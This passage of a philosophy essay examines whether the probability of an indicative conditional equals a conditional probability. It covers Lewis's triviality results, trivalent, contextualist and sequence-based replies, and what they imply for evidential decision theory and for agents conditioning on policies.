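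Paraphrase is harder for a sentence such as "if it broke if it was dropped, it was fragile", said of a glass someone had held above the floor. But such sentences are a problem for rival theories too. On the material reading, the sentence is false if nobody dropped the glass and it wasn't fragile, which is hardly what a speaker means. Edgington (2009), in *Conditionals, truth, and assertion*, makes a similar complaint against Frank Jackson, who accepts the material reading and adds a special rule about when to assert a conditional. If conditionals were ordinary propositions, it would be strange that everyone finds the complex ones so hard. Still, Edgington agrees that a systematic account would be better than a list of paraphrases.

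Someone can learn a conditional without a new proposition to condition on. If she trusts the warning "if you press that switch, there will be an explosion", she raises her probability for an explosion given that she presses it. Timothy Williamson gives an example where this fails. A nuclear plant has several warning lights connected to one detector. If the detector is working, every light is red when the core is overheating and green when it is not. If the detector is broken, each light is red or green at random. One engineer sees only a red light and reports, "If the detector is working, the core is overheating." Another sees only a green light and reports, "If the detector is working, the core is not overheating." Both have reasoned correctly, but a controller who trusts them cannot give both outcomes a high probability conditional on the detector working.

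Williamson uses the case to support the material reading, on which the reports are compatible and together entail that the detector is broken. Edgington can reach the same conclusion, because anyone certain of a conditional is committed to the material conditional. She also points out that testimony usually conveys more than the material conditional. A doctor who says, "It's unlikely that if you catch the virus, you'll be seriously ill", has not told the patient that he will probably catch it, though that would follow on the material reading. Her reply seems good enough for reports about simple conditionals.

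### True, false or void

Adams admitted that some conditionals seem to turn out true. If it rains, we want to say that "if it rains, they will cancel the match" has been verified if the organisers cancel and falsified if the match goes ahead. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had built a theory around this idea in the 1930s, and Mura reports that his unpublished manuscripts contain a detailed version from as early as 1928. On this theory, "if A, then C" is true when A and C are both true, false when A is true and C is false, and void when A is false, like a conditional bet that is off if the condition fails. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later described the assertion of a conditional in the same way, saying that if A turns out false, it is "as if it had never been made".

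The probability of a sentence is normally the total credence in the possibilities where it is true. That would give "if it landed even, it landed on two" a probability of only 1/6. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2022), in *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals*, instead leave out the possibilities where the sentence is void, as a gambler does when working out fair odds:

P(A → C) = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false))

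The die conditional is true on two, false on four and six, and void on odd rolls. Its probability is therefore 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3. In general, the probability is P(A and C) divided by P(A), so Stalnaker's thesis follows from the definition whenever A and C contain no conditionals.

Lines 2 and 3 of Lewis's proof hold on this account. "If it landed on two, then if it landed even, it landed on two" has a probability of 1, and the version that begins "if it didn't land on two" has a probability of 0. Line 1 fails. It would make the probability of the conditional

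1 × 1/6 + 0 × 5/6 = 1/6

when the right answer is 1/3. The weights 1/6 and 5/6 are shares of all six faces, but the conditional has a truth value on only three of them. If we use shares of those three faces, the weights become 1/3 and 2/3, and the sum comes out right.

Hájek's counting argument also fails here. If w1, w2 and w3 are equally likely, "if w1 or w2, then w1" is true in one world, false in another and void in the third, so its probability is 1/2. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger also show, in *Gibbardian Collapse and Trivalent Conditionals* (2020), that import-export can hold without making "if" the material conditional. Someone who is certain of "not A, or C" can still infer "if A, C", as the example of the two balls requires. But if she is less than certain, the two sentences can have different probabilities.

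Keeping import-export requires restricting modus ponens. In the election example, a Republican win is likely and the nested conditional about Reagan and Anderson is certain, yet "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" is improbable. Égré and colleagues accept this, and allow modus ponens with nested conditionals only when the premises are certain. The restriction fits what people say about the election, and it seems less serious than it sounds because modus ponens remains safe for simple conditionals.

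Joining two conditionals with "and" produces more awkward results. Suppose a mother promises her children that if the next day is dry, the family will go to the beach, and if it is wet, they will go to the cinema. The children are 99% confident of each half. One half must be void, and on de Finetti's rules a conjunction is true only if both halves are true. So the promise can be false but cannot be true, and its probability is 0.

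William Cooper proposed a different rule in 1968, which Égré and colleagues adopt. Under this rule, a void sentence makes no difference to a conjunction, so the promise is true if the day is dry and the family goes to the beach. This gives the promise the correct probability, 0.99. But Cooper's rule can also make a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. For example, "the die didn't land on two, and if it landed even, it landed on two" is true on every odd roll and false on every even one, so its probability is 1/2, although the second half alone has a probability of 1/3. Égré and colleagues defend such results as correct for bets, since the whole bet can win when a bet on one part is called off. They also cite experiments by Paolo Santorio and Alexis Wellwood that found the same pattern in people's reasoning with conditionals. Still, it is hard to believe that an even-money bet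 on the die sentence is fair.

Truth also matters less on this theory than it usually does. "If you press that button, there will be an explosion" is not true if the listener heeds the warning, but nobody would fault the speaker for that. Believing a conditional is therefore not the same as believing that it is true. A valid argument also can't be defined as one that always preserves truth, because "if A, C" would then entail "A and C".

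The definition of probability above guarantees the thesis only for simple conditionals. In *Trivalent Conditionals* (2023), Égré, Rossi and Sprenger go further and derive Stalnaker's thesis as a theorem, along with a generalised form of conditioning for learning conditionals. The thesis therefore holds, but only for an agent whose probabilities for conditionals do not satisfy the ordinary axioms.

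### Conditionals as random quantities

A gambler whose bet is off gets her stake back. This suggests giving the conditional a number when A is false, rather than leaving it void. Richard Jeffrey, Robert Stalnaker and others have treated "if A, C" as a random quantity, which is a number that depends on how things turn out. It is 1 if A and C are both true, 0 if A is true and C is false, and P(C|A) if A is false. Its expected value is

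P(A and C) × 1 + P(A and not C) × 0 + P(not A) × P(C|A)

= P(A) × P(C|A) + P(not A) × P(C|A)

= P(C|A)

For the die this is 1/6 + 0 + (1/2 × 1/3), which is again 1/3.

| Result of the roll | Material conditional | True, false or void | Random quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | true | true | 1 |
| Four or six | false | false | 0 |
| One, three or five | true | void | 1/3 |
| Probability or expected value | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

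Sanfilippo and colleagues address the worry that it is circular to use P(C|A) in working out the value of a sentence whose probability is P(C|A). They reply that the agent first settles on a price x for the conditional bet, and x then becomes the refund if A is false. The value x can also be read as a refinement of Stalnaker's theory of closest worlds. If a die lands on three, none of the even rolls is closer than the others, so we can evaluate "if the roll is even, it is a two" by picking an even roll at random, which has a 1/3 chance of being a two.

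On this account line 1 of Lewis's proof is correct, and the mistake is in lines 2 and 3. Given that the die did not land on two, the conditional is worth 0 on four and six and 1/3 on each of the three odd faces. The average over these five faces is 1/5, whereas line 3 requires 0. Line 1 then gives

1 × 1/6 + 1/5 × 5/6 = 1/3

as it should. (Line 2 holds in this example only because every roll of two is an even roll.) An agent who really learns that the die did not land on two will lower her probability for "two" given "even" to 0, and the refund on odd rolls falls to 0 as well. So her new attitude to the conditional is not the one that she would get by conditioning the old random quantity. She has to work it out afresh from her new credences about the die.

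Sanfilippo and colleagues therefore reject import-export. They assign a value of 1/5 to "if it didn't land on two, then if it landed even, it landed on two" and 0 to "if it didn't land on two and it landed even, it landed on two". This is hard to accept, since most people would find the nested sentence just as absurd as the other.

The account handles the trip to the beach or the cinema well. When two conditionals have incompatible antecedents, the value of their conjunction is the product of their conditional probabilities, which here is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. But the same rule gives bad answers in other cases, such as Richard Bradley's example in which you must choose one of two urns, exactly one of which contains a prize. "If you choose the left urn, you will win" and "if you choose the right urn, you will win" each have a value of 0.5, so the rule gives their conjunction a value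 of 0.25. It should be 0, because the prize can't be in both urns.

In Mark Lance's example, the probability comes out too low instead of too high. There is a 50% chance that a werewolf is in the area, and if it is, it will kill anyone who goes out. "If John went out the back door, he was killed, and if he went out the front door, he was killed" should have a probability of 0.5, but again gets 0.25. Both problems arise because a conditional has the same value in every possibility where its antecedent is false. If you pick the left urn and win, you know that the right urn was empty, yet "if I pick the right urn, I'll win" keeps its value of 0.5. Some defenders accept these results. The urn result is hard to accept, because anyone choosing between two options may well want to consider both conditionals at once.

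Douven and Dietz raise another objection, about learning a conditional. Harry thinks that his friend Sue probably failed an exam, so he is surprised to see her buying skiing equipment. He then hears that if she passed, she will go on a skiing holiday. Harry should now be more confident that she passed. But if a conditional's probability is P(C|A), it seems that learning the conditional should not affect the probability of A. Sanfilippo and colleagues reply that Harry also has evidence from the shopping, which suggests that Sue is going skiing. When they add "she will go skiing" to the conditional, their theory never lowers the probability that she passed, and can raise it. This seems right, since Harry would have learned little about the exam from the conditional if he had not seen her shopping.

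### "If" as a restrictor

The linguist Angelika Kratzer thinks that the search for a conditional proposition rests on a mistake about grammar. In "usually, if Mary visits, she brings her dog", the "if" clause restricts "usually" to the occasions when Mary visits. Lewis proposed this treatment for words like "usually" in 1975, and Kratzer extended it to all conditionals. On her view, "there is a 1/3 chance that if the die landed even, it landed on two" means that the chance of a two, among the even rolls, is 1/3. This states a conditional probability and does not assign a probability to any conditional proposition. Kratzer can therefore explain why Stalnaker's thesis seems true without accepting it, and many linguists have concluded that the triviality results do not threaten her view.

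However, many conditionals contain no word like "usually" or "probably". Kratzer says that these contain a silent operator, typically "must", so that "if my keys aren't in my coat, they are on the table" means that they must be on the table if they aren't in my coat. That is a proposition about what the relevant information leaves open, so it ought to have a probability. Charlow (2015), in *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals*, argues without using Stalnaker's thesis that this probability is trivial. He assumes only that the conditional has probability 1 given C and 0 given not-C. By line 1 of Lewis's proof, its probability then equals P(C).

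He derives the two values from modest assumptions about "must":

- Whatever holds in all the possibilities that an agent's information leaves open must be so, and it must also be so within any part of them that an "if" clause picks out.
- What the information leaves open is the same from the standpoint of each of those possibilities.

Once the agent learns C, C holds in every open possibility, so "if A, it must be that C" is certain. If she learns not-C while A remains open, C is false in every open possibility where A is true, so the conditional is certainly false. Charlow then assumes that her credences after learning something equal her earlier credences conditional on it. Her earlier credence in the conditional is therefore 1 given C and 0 given not-C, which are the two values he needs.

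Charlow argues that this result is a problem even though Kratzer does not need the silent-"must" proposition to have an interesting probability, because Stalnaker's thesis still holds in many cases, whether or not Kratzer wants it to. It holds whenever the conditional has the same truth value as C if A is true, and learning A leaves the agent's credence in the conditional unchanged. "If the gardener is innocent, the butler is guilty" normally meets both conditions. In such cases P(C|A) equals the probability of the conditional, which by Charlow's theorem equals P(C). So learning that the gardener is innocent could not raise the probability that the butler is guilty, which is absurd.

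One of Charlow's own examples shows that the assumption about learning is the weak point. In a fair lottery with three tickets, "ticket 1 must have won" has probability 0 before anyone knows the result. By the ratio formula, it still has probability 0 given that ticket 1 won. But someone who learns that ticket 1 won will be certain that it must have won. Similarly, if "must" covers every even roll that is still possible, the die conditional "if it landed even, it must have landed on two" is certainly false before the agent learns anything. Its probability is therefore 0, but Charlow's theorem requires it to be 1/6.

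Charlow suggests repairing the proof by treating conditional probability as basic, so that it always matches what an agent would think on supposing the condition. But then the order of a conjunction's parts can affect its probability. "Ticket 1 won, and it must have won" has a probability of 1/3, while "ticket 1 must have won, and it won" has a probability of 0. He finds this tolerable because the order of sentences containing "must" often matters in ordinary speech.

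The other answer is that "must" refers to different information before and after the agent learns something, so the sentence expresses a different proposition each time. Charlow objects that people can be wrong about what must be the case, which would be hard to explain if their own information settled which proposition they were expressing. But he has no conclusive reply, and he notes that other theories of conditionals escape triviality in the same way. The lottery example seems to favour this answer, because only the agent's information has changed. Kratzer's account can therefore avoid the theorem, but her point about grammar is not enough without this appeal to context.

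The silent "must" also gives simple conditionals the wrong probabilities. It makes "if the die came up even, it came up two" certainly false, where people say 1/3. *Credences for strict conditionals* describes one possible response, that people who say 1/3 are really judging a hedged sentence to be true, "there is a 1 in 3 chance that if it came up even, it came up two". But the silent "must" causes trouble even without numbers. If conditionals contained it, "It's certainly not the case that Jane will accept if they offer her the job, but she might well accept if they offer it" should be consistent, but it sounds like a contradiction. In *Restriction without Quantification*, Ciardelli argues that people who assess the probability of "if A, C" are not asking how likely it is that C must be true given A. He proposes a different semantics to account for both these probability judgements and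 how conditionals behave under words like "might" and "probably".

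## Replies that build the conditional from context or a larger space of possibilities

Lewis's proof assumes that "if A, C" still expresses the same proposition when an agent's evidence changes. Contextualists about conditionals deny this. They agree that conditionals are true or false, but hold that the proposition a conditional expresses depends on a body of information, usually what the speaker knows.

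### One sentence, many propositions

Some reasons to be a contextualist have nothing to do with probability. In *Counterfactual Probability*, Schultheis retells Allan Gibbard's story about a riverboat poker game in which Pete must call or fold against Stone. Zack has seen Stone's hand and signalled it to Pete. He doesn't know how the game ended, but he knows that Pete would call only with a better hand, so he writes, "If Pete called, he won." Jack has seen both hands and knows that Pete's is worse, so he writes, "If Pete called, he lost." Each man is right given what he knows, yet no single body of information supports both notes. Contextualists conclude that the notes express different propositions, which can both be true.

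Boylan and Mandelkern show where this blocks Lewis's proof. Let E be everything the agent knows, and let the E-conditional be the proposition that "if A, C" expresses relative to E. According to the thesis, her credence in the E-conditional is P(C|A). If she then learns C, her evidence becomes "E and C", and the same words express a new proposition. The thesis makes her certain of this new proposition, but line 2 of the proof requires her to be certain of the E-conditional, to which the thesis no longer applies. Line 3 fails in the same way.

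Lewis thought that the interpretation of "if" had to stay fixed, because otherwise people could not disagree about a conditional or change their minds about one. Van Fraassen (2024), in *Probabilities of Conditionals*, answers with two conversations. In the first, Peter tells Paul, "If you jumped from here you would die," and Paul says no, because he would not jump without a safety net. In the second, Peter says instead that Paul would "most probably" die. Their disagreement goes the same way, and here each man is plainly voicing his own probabilities. This is a fair account of disagreement, but it is less clear what a hearer learns from a conditional if its content depends on information he lacks.

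### Bacon's restricted thesis

Bacon (2015), in *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, gives the most carefully worked-out version of the contextualist reply. He restricts the thesis to cases where the evidence salient in the context, which settles what the conditional means, is the same as the total evidence of the person judging it. The usual examples with cards and dice all satisfy this restriction, because people judge those conditionals in their own context. They therefore support Bacon's restricted thesis just as well as they support Stalnaker's original.

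One of Bacon's examples shows that the restriction is necessary. A car drives in a straight line until it runs out of fuel, somewhere between 0 and 100 miles away, and Bob considers every distance equally likely. He gives a credence of 1/50 to "If the car went at least 50 miles it went exactly 60 miles". Alice started with the same credences, but she has checked the last 30 miles of road and found no car, so her conditional probability for 60 miles given at least 50 is 1/20. If she had to give that credence to the proposition that Bob's sentence expresses, Bob's credence in it would be at least 7/10 × 1/20, or 0.035, because he thinks it 7/10 likely that the car stopped within 70 miles. But his credence is only 1/50, or 0.02. Alice's 1/20 must therefore be her credence in a different proposition, the one that the sentence expresses when she says it.

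Bacon also explains how Bob can understand Alice without knowing what she knows. Suppose there was a 10% chance that someone flipped a fair coin, and that Alice hears about it only if the coin was flipped and landed tails. If she hears nothing, she can truly say, "If the coin was flipped, it landed heads." If she hears the news, the sentence would be false if she said it. Bob can therefore be 95% confident that the sentence would be true if Alice said it, while being only 50% confident of it when he says it himself. For this to work, Alice's words must express the same proposition whether or not she gets the news. So Bacon ties the meaning of "if" to a function that gives Alice's evidence in each possible world, rather than to the evidence she actually has.

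This part of the theory has a problem when people can't tell exactly what their evidence is. Boylan and Schultheis, in *Attitudes, Conditionals and Margins for Error*, use Timothy Williamson's example of Mr Magoo, who looks at a distant tree and can rule out only heights at least 10 inches from the true height. If the tree is 100 inches tall, he is sure that it is not 116 inches, so he should be sure that if it is 100 or 116 inches tall, it is 100. If the tree is 116 inches tall, he should be sure that if it is 100 or 116, it is 116. But a height of 108 inches is compatible with what he is sure of in both cases. If each conditional expresses the same proposition in every case, both must be true in the 108-inch world, which is impossible, since Magoo has not ruled out their antecedent there. Boylan and Schultheis avoid this by letting the conditional depend on the state of belief in which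 someone evaluates it. That restores the thesis at the level of certainty, but it seems to give up some of what Bacon gained, because Bob would again need to know about Alice's state of mind to know which conditional she believes.

Context-sensitivity is also not enough by itself. Korzukhin (2014), in *Contextualist Theories of the Indicative Conditional and Stalnaker's Thesis*, argues that no context-sensitive theory satisfies the thesis if it accepts three plausible assumptions:

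- Whether "if A, C" is true in a world depends only on that world and on which A-worlds the relevant evidence leaves open.
- Someone can learn a conditional without learning that its antecedent and consequent are both true.
- When people revise their beliefs, they do not reduce probabilities to zero unnecessarily.

The first assumption causes difficulty even in the single-update proof, where the agent learns that either the die landed even or "if it landed even, it landed on two" is true. This evidence rules out some odd rolls but no even ones. On the first assumption, the conditional therefore keeps its truth value in every remaining world, and the proof still goes through. A contextualist must either let "if" depend on more than the open A-worlds or restrict what the agent can learn. Dorr and Mandelkern (2026), in *Sequence and Consequence*, describe Bacon's consistency result as one for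 evidence that contains no conditionals, so his theory does the latter.

### Infinite sequences of worlds

The contextualist's claim that the right proposition changes with the evidence does not show that there is a right proposition for even one state of belief. The counting argument proves that an agent's ordinary possibilities do not always supply one. In 1976 van Fraassen found one in a larger space of possibilities. His construction in effect picks an A-world at random, whereas Stalnaker's account uses the closest A-world.

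Kaufmann (2022), in *Bernoulli Semantics and Ordinal Semantics for Conditionals*, sets out the full construction. Each point in the new space is an infinite sequence of worlds, a possible result of endlessly drawing worlds at random, with replacement, using the probabilities that P gives. The draws are independent, so the probability that the first world is in X, the second in Y and the third in Z is P(X) × P(Y) × P(Z).

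A factual proposition, meaning one that contains no conditionals, is true at a sequence if it is true at the first world in it. It therefore keeps its old probability. The conditional A → C is true at a sequence if the first A-world in the sequence is a C-world. This can happen in infinitely many ways. The first world may be an A-world where C is true, which has probability P(A and C). Or the first world may be a not-A world and the second an A-world where C is true, which has probability P(not A) × P(A and C), and so on. No two of these can happen together, so

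P(A → C) = P(A and C) × (1 + P(not A) + P(not A)² + P(not A)³ + …)

The series in brackets is geometric and sums to 1 / (1 − P(not A)), which is 1 / P(A). This leaves

P(A → C) = P(A and C) / P(A) = P(C|A)

For "if the die landed even, it landed on two", the terms are 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and so on, and they add up to 1/3.

The series has a finite sum only if P(A) is above zero, because every term in the brackets is 1 when P(A) is zero. In that case, almost every sequence contains no A-world, so the search for one never ends and evaluating the conditional requires a convention. Van Fraassen counts the conditional as true at such sequences, which gives "if A, C" and "if A, not C" a probability of 1 each. Kaufmann's earlier work leaves it without a truth value. Neither convention gives any information about what to expect given A.

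The counting argument used three equally likely worlds, w1, w2 and w3, and the conditional "if w1 or w2, then w1", which must have probability 1/2. In van Fraassen's space, the conditional is true at every sequence that starts with w1 and false at every sequence that starts with w2. Among the sequences that start with w3, it is true at those where w1 turns up before w2, which make up half of them by probability. Its total probability is therefore 1/3 plus half of 1/3, which is 1/2. The smaller space had no proposition with this probability because a set of whole worlds can't include half of w3.

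With finitely many worlds, sequences without repetition are enough for simple conditionals. Boylan and Mandelkern use a coin that has an even chance of never being flipped (N) and otherwise lands heads (H) or tails (T). There are six orders in which to draw the three worlds without putting any back:

| Order of worlds | Probability | "If it was flipped, it landed heads" | "If it didn't land heads, it wasn't flipped" |
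|---|---|---|---|
| N, H, T | 1/4 | true | true |
| N, T, H | 1/4 | false | true |
| H, N, T | 1/6 | true | true |
| H, T, N | 1/12 | true | false |
| T, N, H | 1/6 | false | false |
| T, H, N | 1/12 | false | false |

The first conditional has a probability of 1/2 and the second 2/3, and both figures equal the conditional probabilities. Now the agent learns that someone flipped the coin. She rules out the first two orders and doubles the probabilities of the rest. "If it didn't land heads, it wasn't flipped" should now have a probability of 0, but it is still true on the order H, N, T, so its probability is 1/3. (Boylan and Mandelkern's notes give 1/4, which appears to be a slip.)

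Their repair combines the construction with contextualism. Relative to evidence E, one searches for the first world where both A and E hold. Once the agent knows that the coin was flipped, the search on H, N, T skips N and stops at T, so the new conditional is false on every remaining order. The old proposition still has a probability of 1/3, but the sentence no longer expresses it for her.

### How far the match extends

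This repair works for ordinary factual evidence, and Dorr and Mandelkern prove that it can also work for some evidence that contains conditionals. In van Fraassen's models, the match survives if the agent learns a simple conditional, or several joined by "and", as long as the antecedent of the conditional she is judging includes what she has learned. But Dorr and Mandelkern also prove that no non-trivial model can preserve the match for all evidence of the form "A, or if B, C". What the agent learns in the single-update proof has this form, so the trouble there is not due to a poor choice of model.

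The other limit concerns antecedents, and it holds even if the agent learns nothing. Van Fraassen showed that the thesis covers "if A, then if B, C" and "if C if B, then D", where the letters stand for factual sentences. According to Kaufmann, he expected it to fail for more complicated conditionals but did not know that it did. Dorr and Mandelkern extend the positive result to any consequent at all, however complex, and to any antecedent made of simple conditionals joined by "and". They also locate the failures. The thesis cannot hold non-trivially for all antecedents of these forms:

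- "A, or if B, C", in any model that keeps Stalnaker's logic (this is the result in Stalnaker's letter to van Fraassen, which he wrote in 1974).
- "If B if A, then C", in any such model that also treats "if A, then if A and B, C" as equivalent to "if A and B, C".
- "If A, then if B, C", in van Fraassen's sequences.

Kaufmann reports a concrete failure of the second kind, found by McCutcheon, which can be worked out for the die. Let X be "if it landed on two if it landed even, then it landed even". X has a probability of 1/2. Every roll of two makes X true, so the probability of "two" given X is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. But the conditional "if X, it landed on two" has a probability of 2/3 in van Fraassen's space. X is false at a sequence only if the earliest point from which the first even roll is a two is an odd roll. The first point where X is true is then that two, so the conditional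 is true whenever X is false. This case has a probability of 1/2, and rolls of two add another 1/6.

The error arises because neighbouring points in a sequence share nearly all their worlds, so what made X false at one point affects what happens at the next. Bacon avoids it with much longer sequences, built from infinite blocks of worlds. When an antecedent contains a conditional, the search jumps a whole block at a time, and the blocks are independent of each other. The thesis then holds for every conditional, no matter how deeply nested. Van Fraassen had already proved a result of this kind in 1976 with a different construction and a weaker logic.

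This approach requires giving up a principle called reciprocity, which says that when "if A, B" and "if B, A" are both true, anything that is true if A is also true if B. Stalnaker's proof depends on it. Bacon doesn't consider this a great loss, since philosophers have proposed several counterexamples to the principle, while Dorr and Mandelkern find it plausible, along with the rest of Stalnaker's logic. Because Stalnaker's argument takes place within a single context, Schultheis's claim that the context-bound thesis is free of all triviality results is true only for those who give up reciprocity, as Bacon does.

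It is also doubtful whether the thesis gives the right answers for nested conditionals. Bacon imagines ten vases, of which seven are fragile and two of the fragile ones are priceless. He asks how likely it is, after an earthquake, that vase eight is priceless if it broke if it was dropped. He answers 2/7, since the vases that break if dropped are just the fragile ones. Kaufmann calculates that Bacon's own model gives a lower probability, about 0.24 if there is an even chance that the vase fell. This is because when the vase did not fall, the model draws some other world where it did, and the vase may be fragile in that world even if it is actually shatterproof.

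To solve this, Kaufmann draws only worlds that agree with the first one on relevant facts that do not depend causally on the antecedent, such as whether the vase is fragile. This gives 2/7. But with the same method, the thesis can fail for simple conditionals. In a case from Boylan and Mandelkern, David tosses a fair coin to choose between two urns of ten marbles. The first holds eight red marbles and two black, all spotted. The second holds two red and eight black, with no spots. The conditional probability that his marble is spotted, given that it is red, is 0.8. But if we hold the urn fixed, "if he picks a red marble, it will be spotted" is true exactly when he has the first urn, so its probability is 0.5. Boylan and Mandelkern find both answers natural. If they are right, even the simplest form of the thesis describes only one of two ways to judge an "if" sentence. Someone who answers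 0.5 reasons much as Alice, the office worker, did when she supposed that the fire alarm had gone off and kept everything before it as it was.

Dorr and Mandelkern show that the core of van Fraassen's result does not depend on the peculiar logic of sequences. They replace each sequence with an infinitely branching tree of worlds, and the thesis still holds for factual antecedents and any consequent, with no logic beyond Stalnaker's. So for any one state of belief, each conditional probability equals the probability of some proposition, provided the antecedent is factual and has probability above zero.

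Van Fraassen does not think any proposition will keep matching the conditional probability as the agent learns. He denies that the credence functions that obey the thesis are closed under conditioning. Consider "the die landed on neither two nor six, and it is not the case that if it landed on two or six, it landed on six". This has a probability of 1/3 in his sequences, but no agent who obeys the thesis can be certain of it. She would then be certain that the antecedent is false, and the thesis would give her no reason to reject the conditional. He compares it to "six won't come up, but the chance of six is not zero", which can be true although it would be odd to be certain of it. The comparison makes the failure of closure less surprising, since the second example contains no conditional. He also concedes Lewis's main point, that an agent who updates by conditioning cannot keep one fixed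 proposition for "if A, C" and have its probability equal P(C|A) whatever she learns.

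## Whether the theorems make evaluation by conditional probability incoherent

An agent that follows EDT uses conditioning both to evaluate acts and to learn, so Lewis's theorem may seem to refute its way of evaluating acts, as well as Stalnaker's thesis about "if". The best argument that it does has four steps:

1. To give a state S the weight P(S|A) when evaluating an act A is to believe, to that degree, that if A, then S.
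2. A belief that comes in degrees is a credence in a proposition.
3. Rational credences stay rational, and keep matching the agent's evaluations, when the agent conditions on something new.
4. By Lewis's proof, P(S|A) then equals P(S), so no act is evidence for or against any state.

If the student choosing between studying and a party accepts this, she must use her overall credence in passing, 0.6, for both acts. As before, this gives 6 for studying and 8 for partying, so she goes to the party. Likewise, a driver deciding whether to brake would have to treat a crash as equally likely either way.

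Shaffer (2008), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, uses the triviality results to argue that decision theory as a whole is an inadequate model of planning, whether by people or machines. He claims that a rational agent needs a probability for every statement of the form "if I were to do this and the world were in that state, this would result". He argues that Lewis's theorems refute the most plausible account of such probabilities and that the alternatives also have serious flaws.

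### Evaluating an act without believing a conditional

The four-step argument must be flawed, because the student's credences are consistent. They obey every axiom of probability, and her original values, 9 for studying and 5 for partying, follow from them by arithmetic. Lewis's proof introduces a further proposition, A → C, and shows that no proposition can meet all the requirements placed on it.

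The extra proposition comes in with the claim that to evaluate an act is to believe a conditional. The student does not need to accept any conditional, because her probability of passing given that she studies is the ratio of her credence in "I study and pass" to her credence in "I study", and neither proposition contains an "if". The claim still has some appeal. *How to Believe a Conditional* (1993), by the philosopher Hugh Mellor, calls belief the obvious answer to the question of what it is to accept a conditional.

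Adams's followers say the same of conditional belief in general, and Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, asks whether the view extends to counterfactuals. Spohn (2013), in *A Ranking Theoretic Approach to Conditionals*, calls conditional belief an attitude to two propositions that is generally neither true nor false, though he thinks probabilities are the wrong tool for representing belief. Ciardelli and Ommundsen, who still use probabilities, argue in *Probabilities of conditionals: updating Adams* that the probability of an indicative conditional is a probability under a supposition, so it violates the standard laws for the probabilities of propositions.

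Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* gives an example, quoted in the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review of the book, in which the two kinds of attitude conflict. Bradley would prefer it to be true that he would act bravely if a bully confronted him. But he predicts that if a bully did confront him, he would prefer to run. His preference for bravery is an attitude to a conditional, while his preference for running is an attitude he has on a supposition, which is the kind EDT uses to evaluate acts.

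The claim about updating is true of the student's ordinary credences. If she learns that she will pass, she should value studying at 10 and partying at 12. If she learns that she will fail, the values should be 0 and 2. These are the right values given what she would then know. The mistake is to infer that her present values must be averages of the later ones, weighted by her present credences in passing and failing. The averages are

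0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 for studying

0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8 for partying

which are the numbers that sent her to the party. A credence in a fixed proposition does have to equal an average of this kind. A conditional probability does not, because learning that she will pass also raises her credence that she studies, from 0.5 to 0.75. The correct weights for studying are her probabilities of passing and failing given that she studies, 0.9 and 0.1, and they give 9 again. So the student who argues "I will either pass or fail, and the party is better in both cases" makes the same averaging step as Lewis's proof, but she applies it to something that is not a credence in a proposition.

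An evidential agent can escape the triviality results by denying that its evaluations are credences in conditionals. This is better than agreeing with van Fraassen that rational credences are not closed under conditioning, which would be strange for an agent that conditions every time it considers an act. The same denial answers Shaffer's objection about coherence, because Jeffrey's formula doesn't require a probability for any statement about what would result from an act. Shaffer also objects that conditional probabilities leave out what the agent knows about causes, but an agent can be ignorant of causes and still be coherent.

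### Reporting, betting on and embedding a conditional

The theorems still imply that the agent can't store an evaluation as its credence in one proposition whose content stays fixed as the agent learns.

This hardly matters for reporting an evaluation. The student can say "if I study, I'll probably pass", and her friends will understand what she expects on that supposition. She can also bet, but the bets need more care. Suppose she buys a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if she studies and passes, pays nothing if she studies and fails, and refunds her 90 cents if she goes to the party. The price is fair because her probability of passing given that she studies is 0.9. If she then learns that she will fail, that probability drops to 0. But the ticket is still worth about 79 cents to her, because she now thinks it 87.5% likely that she will go to the party and get her money back. The ticket's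 value no longer matches her evaluation, so she would need a new ticket at a new price.

She has a harder time using the conditional inside a longer thought, such as "either I'll pass if I study, or the exam is unfair", where she faces the same difficulties as Adams's followers. The difficulty is greatest when she wants to suppose that a conditional is true, because she can condition only on a proposition.

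### Conditioning on a policy

Agents need to suppose conditionals when they choose policies. A policy specifies what to do if the agent makes a certain observation, and the agent may want to choose one before it observes anything. Garrabrant's (2017) AI Alignment Forum post *Conditioning on Conditionals* discusses an agent that follows EDT but is "updateless", meaning that it evaluates its options with its original credences, without conditioning on what it has observed. This agent wants to condition on taking act *a* given observation *O*, and it isn't obvious what this means.

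The material conditional "not O, or a" is at least a proposition, but it gives bad results. Suppose a traveller thinks there is a 1/2 chance that there will be no train home (O). If there is no train, she expects to walk (a) with probability 0.2 and to take a taxi with probability 0.8. Conditioning on "there is a train, or I walk" eliminates the cases in which she takes a taxi. What remains is a probability of 0.5 for a train and 0.1 for no train and a walk, so the new probability of no train is

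0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 1/6

Her choice about how to get home seems to have made the train much more likely to come. This can also lead her to the wrong policy. Say that the train is worth 10 to her, a taxi 6 and a walk 4:

| Policy | Chance of no train, material conditional | Value | Chance of no train, Garrabrant's method | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If there is no train, walk | 1/6 | 9.0 | 1/2 | 7 |
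| If there is no train, take a taxi | 4/9 | 8.2 | 1/2 | 8 |

If the agent treats her policies as material conditionals, she adopts the policy of walking when there is no train, even though a taxi would be better. This policy scores well only because she is unlikely to walk, so assuming that she walks if there is no train rules out most of the cases without a train.

Garrabrant proposes to look for new credences Q that stay as close as possible to the old credences P while making a certain given O. He measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all the possibilities. The divergence is infinite if Q gives zero to something that P does not, so he first requires Q(a|O) to equal some number x below 1 and then lets x approach 1. The divergence has one part that depends on how Q divides probability between O and not-O, and another that depends on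 how Q divides O among the acts. The requirement affects only the division among the acts, so the best Q leaves the probability of O where it was. The traveller still thinks there is a 1/2 chance of no train, and all of that probability now goes to walking. (If P and Q trade places in the formula, the result is the same as conditioning on the material conditional.)

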